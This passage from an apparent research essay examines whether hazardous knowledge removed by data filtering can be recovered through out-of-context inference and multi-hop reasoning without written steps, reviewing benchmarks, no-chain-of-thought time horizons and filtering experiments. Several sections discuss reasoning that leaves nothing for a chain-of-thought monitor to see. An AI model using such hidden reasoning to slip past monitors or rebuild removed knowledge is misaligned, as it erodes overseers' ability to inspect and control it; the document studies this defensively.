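Researchers call this a form of out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines the term as reaching a conclusion through non-trivial reasoning that doesn't appear in the model's context window, which holds the prompt and the model's output so far. The definition covers two-hop answers given without written steps and inductive reasoning, in which a model infers a pattern from many separate observations.

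The experimental method comes from *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a model could use descriptions of a safety test in its training data to pass that test. The researchers trained models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They then asked the models to reply as Pangolin, without mentioning German or allowing written reasoning. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model showed no clear improvement. After training on 300 paraphrases of each, it performed the right task 17% of the time, compared with 2% without training. When the model had to combine two documents, one about Pangolin's maker and one about its behaviour, the best score was 9%. Larger models did better, but the training documents stated the key facts outright for all of them.

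### Naming City 50337

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could infer a fact that their training documents never stated outright. They said they were motivated by the possibility that a developer censoring training data might delete every explicit mention of a hazardous fact but leave implicit evidence of it in other documents. They chose a hidden value, generated training documents that each revealed a little about it, and then asked different kinds of questions that a model could answer reliably only if it had inferred the value.

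In the best-known test, the hidden fact is the identity of a city. The researchers labelled Paris "City 50337" and gave similar labels to São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They trained GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short documents, nearly all of which gave the distance or compass direction between a numbered city and a known one. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers shifted each distance at random by up to 200 km. They asked the model which city each number stood for. The prompt contained no distances, and the model had to answer immediately.

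On average, ten GPT-3.5 models trained this way named the right city 56% of the time. A model might often say "Paris" just because Paris is famous, so the researchers also measured how often it gave that answer regardless of which numbered city they asked about. The models clearly beat this baseline. They could also use what they had inferred: when asked for a common food in the city, they gave the right option an average probability of 57%, even though the four wrong options came from nearby countries.

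The task is easier than it sounds. Three exact distances are normally enough to fix a point on the globe, and the models had distances and directions between each hidden city and 500 known ones. Every prompt also explained that a GPS company used the numbers to encode real cities, which narrowed the possible answers. And the hidden cities were all famous. When the researchers tried Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. The model's existing bias toward the better-known city outweighed the hints. A similar bias could keep a model from recovering an obscure deleted fact if a more familiar wrong answer fits the hints almost as well.

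### Coins and functions

The coin task shows how much evidence a model can gather. Each training document reported the result of a single flip, and the model later had to say whether a biased coin landed on one side 70% or 80% of the time. Even the best possible decision rule needs at least 122 flips to be right 90% of the time, and the models had 1,500 flips per coin.

Every model preferred the answer 80%, including those trained on a 70% coin, but the models trained on an 80% coin preferred it more strongly. From that difference, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model was trained on in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and in all eight for GPT-4. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would have missed some of what the models had learned from the flips.

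In the function task, GPT-3.5 was trained on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, one pair at a time, under meaningless six-letter names. When asked for a definition, it wrote correct Python code for most of the simple ones. In a separate run, it also handled functions with large constants, such as x + 883. It could also work backwards from an output to a possible input, though the training text never showed this.

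The results were erratic, however. The model defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. It often answered x + 2 or x + 3, so it had recognised that the function added a small number but not which number. It was also poor at combining functions it had inferred. It beat the baseline by 6% when it had to apply one function to the output of another, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract two outputs, although its training included examples of both operations with other functions. This weakness matters for capability removal because a hazardous skill usually requires combining many facts.

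Two other tasks were harder. In one, GPT-3.5 had to infer the hidden values of eight variables, each 0 or 1, from whether various sums of them were odd or even. It gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other, the training data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, and the model had to identify both. It beat the baseline but did poorly overall. Ordinary text rarely labels the thing it gives hints about, so this second result may better indicate what a filtered model would do.

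Treutlein and colleagues tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks, and GPT-4 did better on all of them. On three, the two models had learned the training task about equally well, so GPT-4's advantage came from being better at drawing the conclusion. The researchers still thought 2024 models were unlikely to reconstruct hazardous knowledge this way, because it would require much more complex inferences.

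### When the inference happens

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt. Without a chain of thought, it essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the hidden variables. They took this as evidence that the trained models had probably inferred the hidden values during training, rather than recalling the documents and solving the problem when asked. Evans similarly suggests that some of the reasoning in such cases happens during training, as the model finds a compact way to represent the data.

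If so, the limits on a single forward pass matter less here than for two-hop questions. Training updates the weights thousands of times, and each update can add a little evidence. When someone asks about City 50337, the model only has to recall the result. A monitor would see no reasoning to stop, because the model made the inference during training.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined what the training changes. They repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The model hardly ever inferred the hidden value when the add-on covered every layer, but it often did when the add-on covered a single well-chosen layer, perhaps because that left less room to memorise the training examples.

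The successful add-ons pushed the activations in nearly the same direction whatever the text, much like adding one fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector. Wang and colleagues then trained such vectors directly, and these worked as well as the add-ons or better on the city and function tasks. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single steering vector is also enough for a related ability, describing behaviour the model was trained to show.

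The proposed explanation is that the original model already represents a city such as Tokyo, and training connects the new label to that representation, which makes everything else the model has learned about Tokyo available. This is still a loose hypothesis. The learned vectors looked quite unlike the difference between the activations for the real city and its label, and they varied between training runs.

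If the hypothesis is right, naming City 50337 is more like recognising something familiar than discovering something new. The model already had a detailed concept of Paris and lacked only its link to the number. A model that was never trained on a removed subject may have no such concept for the hints to point to. The function x + 883 is a partial counterexample, since GPT-3.5 could hardly have had a ready-made concept for every such function. But it had learned about addition and numbers, and could build the answer from those. A removed fact that simply combines familiar ideas would therefore be easier to infer than one that needs a new idea.

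A model may also infer things that are false. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, tested five language models and argue that they draw both correct and false inferences from new facts by the same mechanism, which is associating concepts that occur together in training, whether or not one causes the other. Someone trying to recover removed knowledge from a model would get both true and false answers and might be unable to tell them apart.

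### Newer models

Research since 2024 has extended these results, but mostly with different tasks, so there are no newer scores to compare directly with the original ones. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o learned descriptions of invented chatbots and could then infer which chatbot had written a set of sample replies, though not for every kind of behaviour. The smaller GPT-4o mini could not make these inferences.

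*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) used hints closer to ordinary writing, in sentences that expressed reactions without stating the belief behind them. Six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters moved 14 to 23 points towards the belief on kinds of test item that the training had not covered. The shift barely changed when the researchers left out the test items most similar to the training text. The smallest model moved least, but Qwen3 moved by the same amount with 14 billion parameters as with 8 billion. However, these models absorbed an attitude, which is probably easier to pick up than a precise technical fact.

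Models have also improved at inferring things from a prompt, which GPT-3.5 did badly. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) showed models a record of 64 observations and asked them to estimate the underlying rate. If a model used the record fully, its estimate would rise one for one with the rate shown. In three smaller models, it rose by only 0.02, 0.20 and 0.32 for each unit increase. One of these, Qwen3-8B, reached 0.96 when it wrote out a count first. Larger models could estimate the rate without written steps, and were better at this than at counting. Removed knowledge is therefore more likely to return through hints in a prompt than GPT-3.5's results suggested.

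Written reasoning also helps models use evidence from training. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026), models that learned to reason in writing about their training data drew more of the conclusions it left unstated. On syllogisms, they did about as well as a model with the entire training set in its prompt. The benefit carried over to new datasets, whereas adding rephrased training examples helped only with the data they came from.

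### Few hints or many

How much of this applies to filtering depends on what the filter leaves in the training data. Treutlein and colleagues trained their models almost entirely on thousands of consistent hints about a simple hidden value.

Filtering a field might leave only a few weak hints. In the coin task, the number of flips a model needs to tell two rates p and q apart grows roughly in proportion to 1/(q − p)². Separating 70% from 80% takes 122 flips, but by the same calculation separating 70% from 71% takes about 14,000. A model therefore needs about a hundred times as many hints when each is a tenth as strong. In real text, the hints would also be mixed with errors and irrelevant documents, and nothing would mark them as evidence about the same thing.

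The other reading is that a field leaves hints throughout other writing. Researchers in neighbouring subjects use its results, equipment catalogues list the tools it needs, and textbook writers choose examples with it in mind. Pretraining text is also far more varied than the researchers' artificial documents. That variety could help models infer the missing facts, since Berglund and colleagues' models learned from paraphrases but not from repetition.

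Experiments support this second reading, at least for grammar. English speakers accept "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" but not the same sentence ending in "herself". Patil and colleagues (2024) removed direct examples of such patterns from the training text, one pattern at a time, and found that models could still learn them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, searched for the text that made this possible. They trained small models on English Wikipedia and used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affects a given behaviour. For each of 15 patterns, they excluded the direct examples and selected the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the text.

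Retraining without those sentences lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 points more than retraining without a similar random set. For the five patterns with enough direct examples to compare, removing 60,000 indirect sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 direct ones. The indirect sentences shared structure with the pattern much more than they shared words with the test sentences. A filter that searches for telltale terms would miss most hints like these.

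Removing the hints for one pattern lowered accuracy on the others by a median of only 0.3 points, which is encouraging for developers. If hazardous subjects behaved like this, a developer could delete the hints as well and lose little else. That would count against premise 2, which holds that removing the supporting knowledge also removes wanted abilities. But Dai and colleagues needed models trained on the full text to find the hints. They also removed either the hints or direct examples in each run, so they did not test whether removing both would erase the pattern. Hazardous subjects may also behave differently, because nearly every English sentence contains some evidence about grammar, but most contain none about virology.

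A fairer test would use scientific knowledge. *Introducing talkie* presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained only on text from before 1931, and proposes testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. It would be hard to show that the model had inferred the answer. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) treats a correct answer about an event after the training cutoff as a sign that later text has leaked into the training data. That is sensible for a battle or an election, which nobody could have deduced in advance. But a correct answer about an invention could come from either inference or a leak, so researchers would have to search the training text for leaks before crediting the model with an inference.

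## How reasoning without written steps has grown

In an early study of how well models combine facts, Press and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic knowledge. They used the term "compositionality gap" for the proportion of questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both of the single-fact questions correctly. The gap did not shrink with model size. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) also found a gap in newer models, including versions of Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author.

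A constant gap would help a developer who removes hazardous knowledge, because each new model would know more of the supporting facts but be no better at combining them without written steps. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to do this, and posted two test questions on Manifold, a prediction market. The easier one asks for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. The harder one adds the number of faces on a cube to Euler's age at death and asks which element has that atomic number.

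Three years later, Greenblatt tried both questions on newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got the easier one right in all 128 attempts. Gemini got the harder one right 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without them, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time. Both questions had been public since 2023, so the models could have seen the answers in training, and a fair test needed unpublished questions.

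### Chains of unrelated facts

The dataset Greenblatt built in January 2026 chains together real facts that have little to do with each other. Every chain starts with a question whose answer is a whole number, such as an element's atomic number, the age at which a famous person died, or the number of representatives a US state sends to Congress. The next step uses that number to identify something else, such as the element with that atomic number, the state that joined the Union in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in the year 1900 plus the number. Longer chains continue from the state to its motto or its number of counties, or from the prizewinner to a date of birth.

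Greenblatt took some care to exclude lucky answers. Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would score less than 5%. Greenblatt also left phrases like "the 17th US president" out of the chains, because they are so common that a model practically processes them as names, which turns two hops into one. Opus 4.5 recalled 99.7% of the single facts, and it answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could reason in writing.

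Without written reasoning, GPT-4 (2023) answered 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. The table gives results for two later models, with and without a count from 1 to 300 after the question.

| Model | Filler tokens | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | None | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 to 300 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 46% | 18% |
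| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 to 300 | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

How much of the shortfall comes from missing facts? Very little, at least for Opus 4.5. If combining facts cost nothing, a model that recalls each fact 99.7% of the time would answer a two-hop question with probability

0.997 × 0.997 ≈ 0.994

Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4's 31%. So failures to combine facts lowered its score by more than 68 percentage points, while missing facts lowered it by less than one point.

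A similar sum gives a rough expectation for longer chains. Gemini's accuracy fell from 60% on two hops to 34% on three, so it kept 0.34 ÷ 0.60, or about 57%, of its accuracy when a hop was added. If the next hop cost the same proportion, Gemini would get

0.34 × 0.57 ≈ 0.19

or about 19% of four-hop questions right. It did much worse. That would make sense if the network has enough layers for three lookups in a row but seldom for four. But the four-hop questions may also be harder in another way. All the examples Greenblatt prints go through a prizewinner's day of birth or a state's number of counties. A model may know such facts when asked directly and still retrieve them too late in the pass to use them.

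Filler tokens nearly doubled Gemini's score on three-hop questions, and repeating the question several times worked about as well. Neither adds layers, so the gain may come from giving the network more positions where it can attempt the same lookups in parallel. More attempts would raise the chance that at least one finds the bridge entity early enough. Greenblatt did not look inside the models to check this, and could not have done so with commercial ones.

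The Gemini figures are somewhat less certain because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply for the model, counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong, and allowed at most 20 tokens. The model could still have produced reasoning that the service did not return. Greenblatt put the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%, partly because the model failed on four-hop questions, which it probably would have answered correctly with hidden written reasoning.

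Scores also depended heavily on which facts the questions used. On a subset of two-hop questions about what Greenblatt considered better-known facts, Opus 4 scored 52%, up from 31% on the full set. Gemini's score dropped from 60% to 53%, possibly because the subset left out questions about award winners, which Gemini is unusually good at recalling. A single percentage for "two-hop reasoning" is therefore a poor predictor of how a model would do on the facts that surround a removed subject, many of which only specialists need.

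### Adding up facts and following them

Greenblatt also compared two ways of combining facts. In the simpler version, the model had to recall two numbers and add them, as in Gao's easier question. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these right when the prompt repeated the question five times, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% with filler tokens. In the harder version, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum. Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3% and Gemini 3 Pro to 36.0%.

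The harder set leaves out facts about atomic numbers, so the two sets are not perfectly matched, but the drop is far too large for that to explain. A network can look up both numbers at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has added them. Commercial models therefore seem to have the same strength and weakness as Wang, Yue and colleagues' small networks, which learned to compare ages more readily than to follow chains.

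Gemini could also roughly combine many facts at once. When it had to add six recalled numbers, its answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, and the typical total was 288. This suggests that hidden reasoning will recover some removed knowledge well before the rest. A model might already be able to combine half a dozen clues into a decent estimate of a missing quantity, but models from early 2026 were poor at using that estimate to find the next missing item, and that item to find another.

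Multi-hop questions are much easier for models when the prompt contains the facts. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop that listed every possible input and its result. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, the model correctly answered all of the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. The model doesn't have to recall any facts for this task, because it only matches entries in the tables.

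### From hops to minutes

Many reasoning tasks don't divide neatly into hops, so *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper, measured models against the time people need. Its tasks include arithmetic, competition mathematics, science exams, chess puzzles, sudoku, crosswords and predicting the output of code. In most of them, the model must answer with a single token.

The no-CoT time horizon comes from a curve fitted to the results. If people need time t for a task, the curve puts the model's chance of success at

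p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ˢ)

Here h is the horizon, the value of t at which p is one half, and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When s is large, the model solves nearly every task shorter than h and nearly none that are longer, while a small s means that success falls gradually, with no sharp change at h.

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from the first half of 2026, had a horizon of 3.0 minutes. According to Subramani, the horizon had been doubling about once a year. *Think Fast*, using data from 2019 to April 2026, forecasts that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Those dates roughly match yearly doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, which would put the 30-minute mark in the second half of 2029.

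### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model can do a much wider range of tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could, including tasks where it must give a number immediately. It also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which suggested that the horizon may have grown about tenfold.

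The *Think Fast* team ran the model on their own tasks within days and published the results as *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. They put the horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The Institute's figure of 30 minutes, based on mathematics alone, falls within both ranges. If these estimates are right, Astra reached in 2026 roughly the horizon the team had expected for the end of the decade.

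The table compares the two OpenAI models on some of the tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infer a rule from example grids and apply it | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder rules | 1% | 55% |
| Sally-Anne | Work out what characters in a story believe | 59% | 99% |
| N-hop lookup | Follow a chain of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% |
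| Chess puzzles | Find the best move | 34% | 78% |
| Competition maths | Solve contest problems | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Crossword | Answer clues | 14% | 24% |
| A-level exams | Answer multiple-choice school exam questions | 81% | 89% |
| Sudoku | Fill in a grid | 25% | 31% |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets of tasks, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points. The largest gains were on tasks such as the grids and the stories, where the prompt contains all the information and the difficulty lies in the steps. Scores rose less on crosswords and school exams, which depend more on what the model has stored, although the exam scores had less room to rise. Recomposition requires both recalling stored knowledge and working through steps.

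The perfect score on ten lookups is probably among the least relevant results, although it looks like the most relevant. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* doesn't specify whether the model had to recall the ten facts or read them in the prompt. The task's name and the perfect score both suggest that the prompt included a table, as in Greenblatt's test with Opus 4.5, because Astra makes many mistakes on much shorter chains of remembered facts. If the prompt supplies the facts, the result shows that Astra can take ten steps in a row without writing, but it doesn't test stored knowledge.

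### How firm the estimate is

The test had too few long tasks to find Astra's limit. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the task sets, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Fitting the curve to its real results gave a horizon of 150 minutes, with a steepness s of only 0.28. On a curve that flat, a model still succeeds on 35% of tasks that take ten times as long as its horizon. When the team resampled the data to measure the uncertainty, the estimates of the horizon started at 13 minutes and had no upper bound.

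They therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This steepened the curve and lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to 1 hour. As a check, they removed the sets on which Astra's scores hardly varied and got 9.2 minutes, which they consider too low because removing those sets excludes the model's best results.

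Commenters on the post objected that the range depends on the imaginary failures. Astra had solved a good share of the longest real tasks, and one commenter thought it might well manage about half of new tasks lasting two to four hours. On that view, Astra has no well-defined horizon because its success rate doesn't follow this kind of curve, and people should conclude only that the figure would be above 8 minutes. The team replied that Astra already fails on some puzzles that take people minutes, so it would be surprising if it could do 32 hours of human work without writing anything. They also showed that adding a single imaginary set at 32 hours gives a median of 1.6 hours, while adding twenty sets starting at 1 hour gives 13 minutes.

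The objection seems right about the upper end. The lower end is more reliable, but it doesn't prove a jump by itself, because GPT-5.5's uncertainty range of 0.84 to 62 minutes covers all of Astra's. Scores on identical tasks are better evidence, because much of that uncertainty cancels out. Even there, conditions differed slightly. Astra got a system prompt telling it to answer from immediate recall, and the team took one answer per question instead of eight.

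The length of task that Astra completes 80% of the time is far less sensitive to these choices. It is about 1 minute without the imaginary tasks and 1.5 minutes with them. This number would matter more than the 50% horizon to someone who needs a long derivation to be right and can't check it.

### Remembered facts in the newest models

Subramani informally tested Astra and its OpenAI predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with 24 questions about stored facts, asking each model every question at least 20 times. Subramani had first suspected that Astra's scores on other tests came from training on their problems. That became hard to believe once Astra also did well on questions Subramani had just made up.

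Four of the questions form a series in which each adds a step to the one before. In the last three steps of every question, the model has to recall which inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the element with that atomic number. The questions differ in how they identify the city.

| How the question identifies the city | Steps | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
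|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

With 20 to 50 attempts at each question, the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the fall to 20% is probably real. Subramani puts Astra's limit at four or five hops when at least one of the facts is somewhat rare, and Sol's at two or three.

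These figures can't be compared with Greenblatt's, because Subramani chose which questions to highlight based on Sol doing badly on them, and because a single odd fact, such as the name of one airport, affects the whole ladder. Running Greenblatt's dataset on Astra would give a proper comparison. Still, every model Greenblatt tested in January failed on four-hop chains, and by September a model could complete some of them most of the time.

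The ladder also shows that a time horizon is a poor measure of how well a model reasons from remembered facts. Subramani estimates that anyone who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes the questions Astra often misses. Yet the same model solves half of a broad mix of tasks that take people perhaps 15 minutes or more. A developer who wants to know whether removed knowledge can return through hidden reasoning should count how many hops the model can make through stored facts, rather than rely on the time horizon, which also reflects many other abilities.

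### Better pretraining or repeated layers

OpenAI attributes the improvement mainly to the model being generally more intelligent. Subramani finds this unsatisfying because some specific mechanism must let a network retrieve more facts in sequence, and a model could be just as intelligent while writing out those steps. The main candidate is recurrent depth, which Astra reportedly has and which gives the model a second chance to retrieve each fact.

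The evidence for the other explanation concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Pretraining works by pushing this number down.

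OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes also help. In December, draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gathered evidence for the same strong correlation and also treated architecture as something that can contribute. So the disagreement is mainly about how much each cause contributed to Astra.

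Neither explanation works well alone. The horizon had been growing for years before Astra, and Gemini 3 Pro was already far ahead of GPT-4 on stored facts, so a new design in one model can't account for the whole trend. But a horizon that doubled every year wouldn't obviously grow tenfold within months. Something about Astra was different, whether its layers or an unusually large improvement in pretraining.

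Better pretraining may supply the mechanism that Subramani says is missing. To predict text better, a model has to know rarer facts and recall them more readily. Biran and colleagues found that models often fail at two-hop questions because they identify the bridge entity too late, so a model that recognises it a few layers earlier would succeed more often with the same number of layers. Better pretraining might also leave room for the duplicate copies of facts that Johnston and colleagues think a standard network needs. Nobody has shown that either change happened in a frontier model.

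In Greenblatt's results, Opus 4.5 did worse on the chains than the earlier Opus 4, which is slightly puzzling if general intelligence explains the gains. If perplexity explains them instead, Opus 4 should have the lower perplexity. A broader test would plot the horizon against perplexity for many models and check whether looped models, which repeat layers, sit above the line. draganover wants every leading laboratory to publish its figures for that relationship, as OpenAI has done. To settle the question of looping, the laboratories would also have to disclose which of their models are looped.

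How much control developers have over this growth depends on the answer. A company can choose not to loop its models' layers, though they would perform somewhat worse, but it can't realistically stop improving their predictions, because that is the purpose of pretraining. If most of the growth comes from lower perplexity, any developer whose base models improve should expect their hidden reasoning to improve too. This includes developers that remove hazardous knowledge and publish the weights.

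### Do these scores refute the need for joint exposure?

Karmim and colleagues found that a small model could not combine facts about a person unless its training text had already combined facts about that person. Taken literally, that result is hard to reconcile with Gemini's 60% accuracy. One of Greenblatt's questions asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Very likely no one had written a sentence linking rubidium to that writer through the year, or one linking the number of letters in an inventor's surname to the element with that atomic number. Large models evidently can join two facts that no text has joined. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* had already suggested this using half-invented facts, with a much smaller model and lower accuracy.

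Greenblatt's results don't rule out the weaker requirement that Zhang and colleagues found. In their network, a fact could serve as the last step of a new chain only if it had been the last step of some other chain in training. Greenblatt's facts almost certainly meet that condition, because trillions of words of training text will include most of them at the end of many different chains. People often refer to a year indirectly, for instance as the year after the war ended, and then mention who won a prize in it. Textbooks describe an element by its place in the periodic table before naming it. Success on a new chain therefore doesn't show that a model could use a fact that appeared in training only on its own.

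Gemini's mistakes on three-hop questions fit this reading, though they are too few to prove it. It could give the motto of the state whose place in the order of joining the Union equals the atomic number of selenium, but it failed on the same question for rhodium and cadmium. A model with a fully general method for following chains should do about equally well on all three if it has memorized the facts. Uneven results are more likely if a model learns to use facts in chains one at a time, but they could also come from noise or from differences in how well the model has memorized the facts about each state.

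Researchers could test this directly with an open model whose training text is public. They could search that text for facts that it states plainly but never uses as the end of a longer chain, check that the model knows them, and then ask two-hop questions that end in them. If a large model answered these about as well as questions built on ordinary facts, Zhang and colleagues' requirement would apply only to small networks. If it failed, the growth since GPT-4 would mostly reflect richer exposure and better recall, and filtering out text that uses a field's facts would still have some effect.

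Greenblatt's chains might also understate what models can do, because they deliberately join unrelated facts. Greenblatt told a commenter that the knowledge an AI system needs for a real task is likely to be much more closely associated. The facts around a removed item of chemistry or biology would tend to appear in the same books, and a network trained on many texts that contain two facts together may join them far more easily than it joins Tesla's age and radon. Whether the facts still appear together after filtering depends on what the filter removed.

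## Does removal weaken or strengthen as models grow?

Larger models are better at hidden reasoning, and they also learn more from each passage they read, which matters if a filter lets some passages through. Researchers have studied the effect of size on removal mainly by training fairly small models from scratch, with and without the text they wanted to exclude.

### What filtering takes out

In the largest of these experiments, EleutherAI trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the training text. The stricter version of its filter discarded every document with at least two terms from the list, which removed about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A milder version kept documents that the classifier judged harmless in the final stage, and discarded only about 5% there.

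The models' remaining knowledge was hard to measure because always picking the longest option scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. EleutherAI therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a separate test, it hid the list of options and compared the probability the model gave each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the activations on hazardous text. General abilities hardly changed, though EleutherAI found a slight drop in general knowledge with the stricter filter.

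Filtering did best when EleutherAI trained the models further. After 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered model. Methods applied after training had lasted less than a tenth as long. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores, which is good evidence that they retained little memory of the subject. EleutherAI calls this resistance rather than robustness because it doesn't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good text on the subject.

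EleutherAI tried to make the filtered models' ignorance more durable by adding deliberately false text about the subject, but this often raised their test scores. It suspects that the false text made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. A higher score after filtering therefore doesn't always mean that a model has learned or worked out any facts.

The models were also weak for their size. EleutherAI trained the unfiltered one only until it got about half of the WMDP biology questions right, and didn't train any of them to follow instructions or reason at length. The experiment is strong evidence that filtering can keep facts out of a model, but it can't show whether a model that reasons well would work out the missing facts.

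### A 7,000-fold slowdown

The main evidence that filtering becomes more effective with scale comes from Rathi and Radford, who trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared discarding whole medical documents with two ways of filtering tokens. In one, the medical words stay in the text, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens preserved more biology knowledge than discarding documents.

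They express the effect as a compute slowdown, which they calculate in four steps:

1. Train unfiltered models of different sizes and plot their loss on medical text against the compute used to train them, with both axes on a logarithmic scale. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and is the logarithm of perplexity.
2. Measure the filtered model's loss on the same text.
3. Read off the curve how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach that loss.
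4. Divide the filtered model's compute by that amount.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold when a placeholder replaced the medical tokens and about 30-fold when the filter discarded whole documents.

These numbers are easier to picture as model sizes. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Rathi and Radford increased both together, so compute grew with about the square of the model's size. The equivalent unfiltered models would therefore have about

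1.8 billion ÷ √7,000 ≈ 21 million parameters

1.8 billion ÷ √30 ≈ 330 million parameters

With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters. That is well below the smallest size in the series, so the figure of 7,000, unlike the figure of 30, seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the trained models.

The slowdown grows with scale because the filtered models' loss falls more slowly as compute increases. Suppose that the loss is aC⁻ᵇ for unfiltered models and a′C⁻ᵇ′ for filtered ones, where C is compute and b′ is smaller than b. Setting the two losses equal gives

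slowdown = (a′/a)^(1/b) · C^(1 − b′/b)

which rises with C. If b′ were half of b, for example, 100 times as much compute would make the slowdown 10 times as large. But the filtered model would also match an unfiltered model trained with 10 times as much compute as before, so it would still be getting better at medicine. A developer who worries about a fixed level of dangerous ability needs to know when the filtered model will reach that level, and a growing slowdown only postpones it.

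After training in answering questions, Rathi and Radford's largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. They showed no noticeable loss in general subjects, though token filtering caused a slight loss in biology. The token-filtered models answered ordinary health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These results show no sign that the models rebuilt medical knowledge from biology.

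We would not expect a model with 1.8 billion parameters to rebuild deleted knowledge by reasoning. All the models in these filtering experiments are far smaller than frontier models, and nobody trained them to be strong reasoners. Their results therefore support premise 8, that the advantage of filtering lasts or grows with model size, only for knowledge that a model learns directly from text.

### Teaching the subject back

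*DETER* instead measures the effect of scale by how much medical text a model needs before it predicts PubMed articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. It also tests a new method that filters out medical documents but uses some of them for gradient ascent during pretraining, with one ascent step on medical text after every 50 ordinary steps. The table shows how many tokens each model needed, in millions.

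| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
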